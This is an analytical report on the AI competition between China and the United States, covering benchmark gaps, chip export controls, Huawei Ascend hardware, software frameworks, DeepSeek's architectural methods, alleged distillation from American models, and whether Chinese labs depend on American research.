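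Open-weight models still trail the best American models, which are closed. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January, or by eight points on its index. The frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. When an American lab releases a much better model, the gap in points widens immediately, but the lag in months starts from zero.

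Comparisons of public releases can also understate the American lead. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 21 on the Chrome test, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on general release.

Open-weight rankings may also become a less reliable measure of what Chinese models can do. Alibaba kept the parameters of Qwen4-Max private, as it had with Qwen3-Max in 2025, though it promised smaller versions of the new model soon (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). If other Chinese labs also keep the parameters of their strongest models private, these rankings will no longer include China's best models.

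### The obstacles named in 2023

In 2023 Ding and Xiao attributed the gap between Chinese models and the American frontier partly to conditions inside China, but most of these turned out to matter less than they expected.

The lack of training from human feedback was the first gap to close. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot in March 2023, after Ding and Xiao's sample had ended, it said the model used the technique. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with a related method that needs far fewer human judgements, because a program automatically checks answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and rewards the model for correct ones.

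Chinese-language text may still be scarce, but developers found other training data. In 2025, Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, about 90 times the total for GLM-130B. Earlier Qwen models had generated some of that text. Much of what the benchmarks measure, such as code and mathematics, also depends little on Chinese prose.

Ding correctly expected the government to soften its draft rules. The final measures, which took effect in August 2023, required developers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their training data rather than to guarantee it, and exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public. Chinese labs narrowed the gap under these rules, though they might have moved faster without them.

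Chinese models are still censored, and CAISI warned in 2025 that the censorship in DeepSeek's models could pose risks to users and to American security. Measurements of the gap can't show how much censorship hinders Chinese developers, because tests of code, science and mathematics rarely touch on politics, and a model can score highly on all of them while refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

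Chinese labs have attracted investors despite commercial pressure. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. DeepSeek could draw on its parent hedge fund. Pressure to earn money may still affect what the labs publish, and it is one possible reason Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed.

### Ding's later view and the question of adoption

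By December 2024, Ding thought the limits on data had eased, but he still regarded China as a fast follower. DeepSeek's R1, released a month later, fitted that description well, because DeepSeek had moved quickly in a direction OpenAI had taken four months earlier.

In 2025 and 2026 Ding put more weight on how widely businesses and public bodies use AI, which model scores don't measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro could top every benchmark while most Chinese firms had no staff able to build it into their work. Ding would then be right about the economy even though the gap between models had closed. A rapid rise in the share of Chinese firms that use AI routinely, or in their productivity, would count against him.

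CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models around the world, but downloads in other countries are not evidence of how much factories in China use them.

Low prices and open weights could still weaken Ding's argument. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. One of Ding's main pieces of evidence is that Chinese firms have been slow to move to cloud computing. This may hold them back less than it did with earlier software, because they can run open-weight models on their own machines, though they would still need suitable hardware and people who know how to use it.

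## Do Chinese developers still depend on foreign chips, software and research?

Chinese labs still rely on foreign chips to train their best models, but much less to run them. They still build on American software frameworks, which are free and hard to take away. Their dependence has weakened most in research, and Western developers now use Chinese methods and models too.

### Export controls and the supply of chips

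The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the chip controls in October 2022. At first they covered only chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they compute and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell Chinese customers the H800, which computes about as fast as its H100 but exchanges data more slowly. BIS extended the controls to the H800 a year later, and Nvidia turned to a much slower chip, the H20. In late 2025 the US government approved sales of the more powerful H200.

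In July 2026 a US Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

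Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). China had already been refusing most deliveries. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise says China refused them to build demand for Chinese chips, which would make the shortage partly Beijing's choice.

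Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. In 2023 the Foreign Affairs essay pointed out that they could legally rent the best ones from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

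BIS calculates those units by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes 36,000 units, so about 330 of these chips reach the threshold. That is a small cluster for frontier training. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

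The rule could matter more than the end of H200 sales. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US bans from export to China. It quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have happened abroad. But the article doesn't describe the signs, so it is weak evidence about any particular model.

### Training models and running them

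For Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. The dependence on Nvidia that Ding and Xiao had found in their much smaller sample therefore continued for at least two years after the export controls began.

Blablová and Rahman name iFlytek's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, as the first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, but Huawei had trained PanGu-α on its own Ascend chips almost three years earlier. The discrepancy may come from where the chips were made. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured Huawei's early AI chips. The Foreign Affairs essay listed PanGu-α among three models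 built with "Chinese-made chips", but Huawei had only designed the chips.

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to its technical report. MERICS reports that DeepSeek later found Huawei's Ascend 910C inadequate for training. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Ascend for inference.

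Inference means running a finished model to answer users' questions. A small group of chips can handle each request, and if a chip fails, the operator can send the request to another group. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. The chips exchange results after every step, so one slow connection or crashed chip can hold up all the rest.

| Chip | Year | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
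|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 3.2 |

According to Blablová and Rahman's figures, the theoretical speed of Huawei's 910C is 76% of that of Nvidia's H100, but in DeepSeek's tests it reached about 60%. Quantity was a bigger problem. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. More than half of the advanced chips produced by SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, were reportedly defective, compared with about 10% at TSMC.

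ByteDance and Tencent responded by planning to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei's Ascend chips can also be used for training at some scale. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 of them.

In June 2026 a team including Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek V4 Pro, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and do particular tasks after pre-training on a huge amount of text. The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, which is harder than inference. But it started from a model that DeepSeek had already built, and pre-training is usually the larger job.

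DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). Training would use the newer Ascend 950 and could take place in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design future chips, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. A competitive V5 trained this way would be the best evidence so far that a leading Chinese lab can do without Nvidia, but it is still only a plan, and DeepSeek has had trouble using Ascend chips before.

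Chinese labs also have less computing power overall. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Lin added that serving customers used up most of what Chinese labs had, leaving little for research. This is an insider's rough estimate, and Lin could not have known exactly what American labs owned. But even a tenfold gap would limit how many experimental models a Chinese lab could train.

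### Software frameworks

In 2023 Ding cited a 2021 survey in which only about 3% of respondents said they would use a Chinese framework, such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle or Huawei's MindSpore. Most used PyTorch, which Meta created, or Google's TensorFlow. The respondents were researchers and students in computer vision, so the survey is only indirect evidence about developers of language models.

MERICS later found the same preference on Gitee, a Chinese site for sharing code. A search there for MindSpore returned 684 results, while searches for PyTorch and TensorFlow each returned more than 10,000. MindSpore should have had an advantage on Gitee, because Huawei hosts its development there. PaddlePaddle has done better, especially in industry.

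Chinese developers still depend on American frameworks, but the US government would struggle to use this dependence against them. PyTorch and TensorFlow are open source, so anyone can copy and modify them, and Chinese companies help maintain them. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 and writes extensions that let PyTorch run on Ascend chips.

Nvidia's CUDA, the software that turns a framework's instructions into work for Nvidia's chips, is harder to replace than the frameworks themselves. Developers have refined it since 2007, and most AI code is written for it. Huawei introduced its alternative, CANN, in 2019, and users complained of crashes and poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman. Moving to Huawei's chips can therefore mean rewriting and retesting a lot of code.

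DeepSeek has started this work, releasing Ascend versions of several of its main software libraries on 30 September 2026. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They reason that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei needs a leading lab to prove its chips. But they also found that only a fraction of Ascend 950 parts meet the target specification, so Huawei sells the chip in many weaker variants.

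### From Llama to DeepSeek's own designs

Many Chinese labs started from an American design. Meta began publishing its Llama models in February 2023. MERICS reports that two Chinese start-ups, Baichuan and 01.AI, built their own models with Llama's architecture, which is the arrangement of a model's parts. A lab that borrows an architecture can still train all the parameters itself. In January 2024, DeepSeek wrote that the detailed design of its first general language model largely followed Llama's.

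By May 2024 DeepSeek had a design of its own. Its V2 model introduced multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes. It works as follows:

1. In ordinary attention, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. The key helps to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value carries the information to pass on. Many parallel "heads" each compute their own pair.
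2. The software stores all these keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. With long texts, this store can take up much of a chip's memory.
3. In DeepSeek's method, the model compresses each token into one short list of numbers that all the heads share. The software stores only this list and a few numbers that encode the token's position.
4. When the model needs keys and values, it reconstructs their effect from the short list.

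DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers. Per token and layer, the software would have to store

ordinary attention: 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

latent attention: 512 + 64 = 576 numbers,

or 57 times fewer. But many labs already used a method from Google in which groups of heads share keys and values. With eight groups, that method would store 2,048 numbers, so DeepSeek's real advantage over common practice was closer to a factor of 3.6.

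DeepSeek also changed the mixture-of-experts design by dividing the experts, or sub-networks, into many smaller ones. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 out of 64 experts a quarter of the size takes about the same computation and allows more than 4 billion. In most layers of V3, a small network called a router selects 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. V4-Flash uses a smaller share, about 13 billion of 284 billion (*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026)).

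Both methods build on foreign research, since Google researchers published the attention-based transformer and a sparse mixture-of-experts layer in 2017. American labs build on the same papers, so this does not mean DeepSeek only copies. In American Affairs, Gregory and Hammond call it a "persistent myth" that Chinese companies can only copy, although they also think DeepSeek's advances were overstated.

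Developers abroad have adopted some of this work. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes comparisons of model architectures, found that Mistral Large 3, a French model released in December 2025, had almost the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3 but with fewer, larger experts. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle based the reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 models on GRPO, a DeepSeek method from 2024. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to one question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO therefore doesn't need a second network to estimate how good each answer should be.

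### Western products built on Chinese models

Western companies also use the models themselves. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent because the model was good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 the American maker of the coding tool Cursor acknowledged it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Apple has tested a version of Apple Intelligence in China that uses Qwen (TechNode), but that version is for the Chinese market.

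This dependence is much weaker than China's dependence on Nvidia. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it and switch to another supplier later. If it lost access to the supplier, it would lose only future versions.

Beijing may also want more control over technology exports. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, with simpler licensing for open-source exports. It exempts technology that is already public, so downloaded copies of Qwen and Kimi would be unaffected.

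### Distillation

American labs allege that Chinese developers copied from their models by distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of this and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence.

Anthropic made more detailed allegations in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of the prompts attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which would be useful for training a reasoning model. Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of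 senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders can't check its claims because it did not release the underlying records.

DeepSeek had given its most detailed reply to such charges five months earlier, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. It said the base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have benefited indirectly, but DeepSeek denied adding such text deliberately. This reply answers OpenAI's suspicion about R1 better than it answers Anthropic's later claims about Claude.

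Even if Anthropic's figures are right, distillation can explain only part of Chinese progress. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the text Alibaba used to train Qwen3. They could matter much more in post-training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, about a quarter of the number of exchanges attributed to Moonshot alone.

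Chinese engineers may also depend on American models in their daily work. In November 2026 TechNode carried a report that ByteDance was tightening access to Claude and OpenAI's Codex, even for employees who paid for them personally.

### The slipstream argument

With their slipstream comparison, Toner, Xiao and Ding predicted that Chinese progress would probably slow if foreign innovation did. Ding's suggested explanation at the time was that labs at companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had to meet revenue targets, so it made sense for them to invest in something like GPT-3 only after OpenAI had shown that it worked.

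Chinese developers can come close to matching the leading foreign developers while still depending on their work, so the narrowing gap doesn't show that the dependence has ended. Following also saves money, because followers can skip many of the experiments that failed for the leaders.

A simple model makes the problem clearer. Suppose a Chinese lab's yearly progress is

own progress + copying rate × gap to the American frontier.

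If the frontier rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a lab's gap settles at the size where the lab also gains 14 points a year. A lab that gains 10 points a year from its own work, plus 0.5 from copying for each point it is behind, would settle 8 points behind (10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14). So would a lab that gains only 2 points from its own work, plus 1.5 from copying for each point it is behind (2 + 1.5 × 8 = 14). That is about the gap Epoch AI measured in December 2025. If American progress stopped, both labs would catch up, but after that the first would keep gaining 10 points a year and the second only 2. Toner, Xiao and Ding argue that Chinese labs resemble the second lab, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether they are right.

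A long pause by the leading American labs would directly test how much Chinese developers depend on American research. The American labs' growing secrecy has provided a partial test. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and training methods in 2023, and in 2024 it hid the full reasoning of o1. DeepSeek still matched o1-mini within four months. Chinese labs evidently did not need published methods, but they knew that the approach worked, and they may have learned from American models' outputs.

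In the second half of 2025, the best American scores kept rising while the best Chinese scores barely moved. This fits poorly with the simple argument that Chinese labs improve when they have better American models to copy. A shortage of computing power could explain why the Chinese scores barely moved.

If a Chinese lab opened a major new direction, as OpenAI did with reasoning models, and American labs followed, that would be stronger evidence against the argument. DeepSeek's attention and expert designs made models cheaper to train and run, but did not give them a new kind of ability. At the same January conference as Lin, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that Chinese researchers excelled at optimising within existing frameworks but lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm" (eWeek). Yao still thought a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to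 five years.
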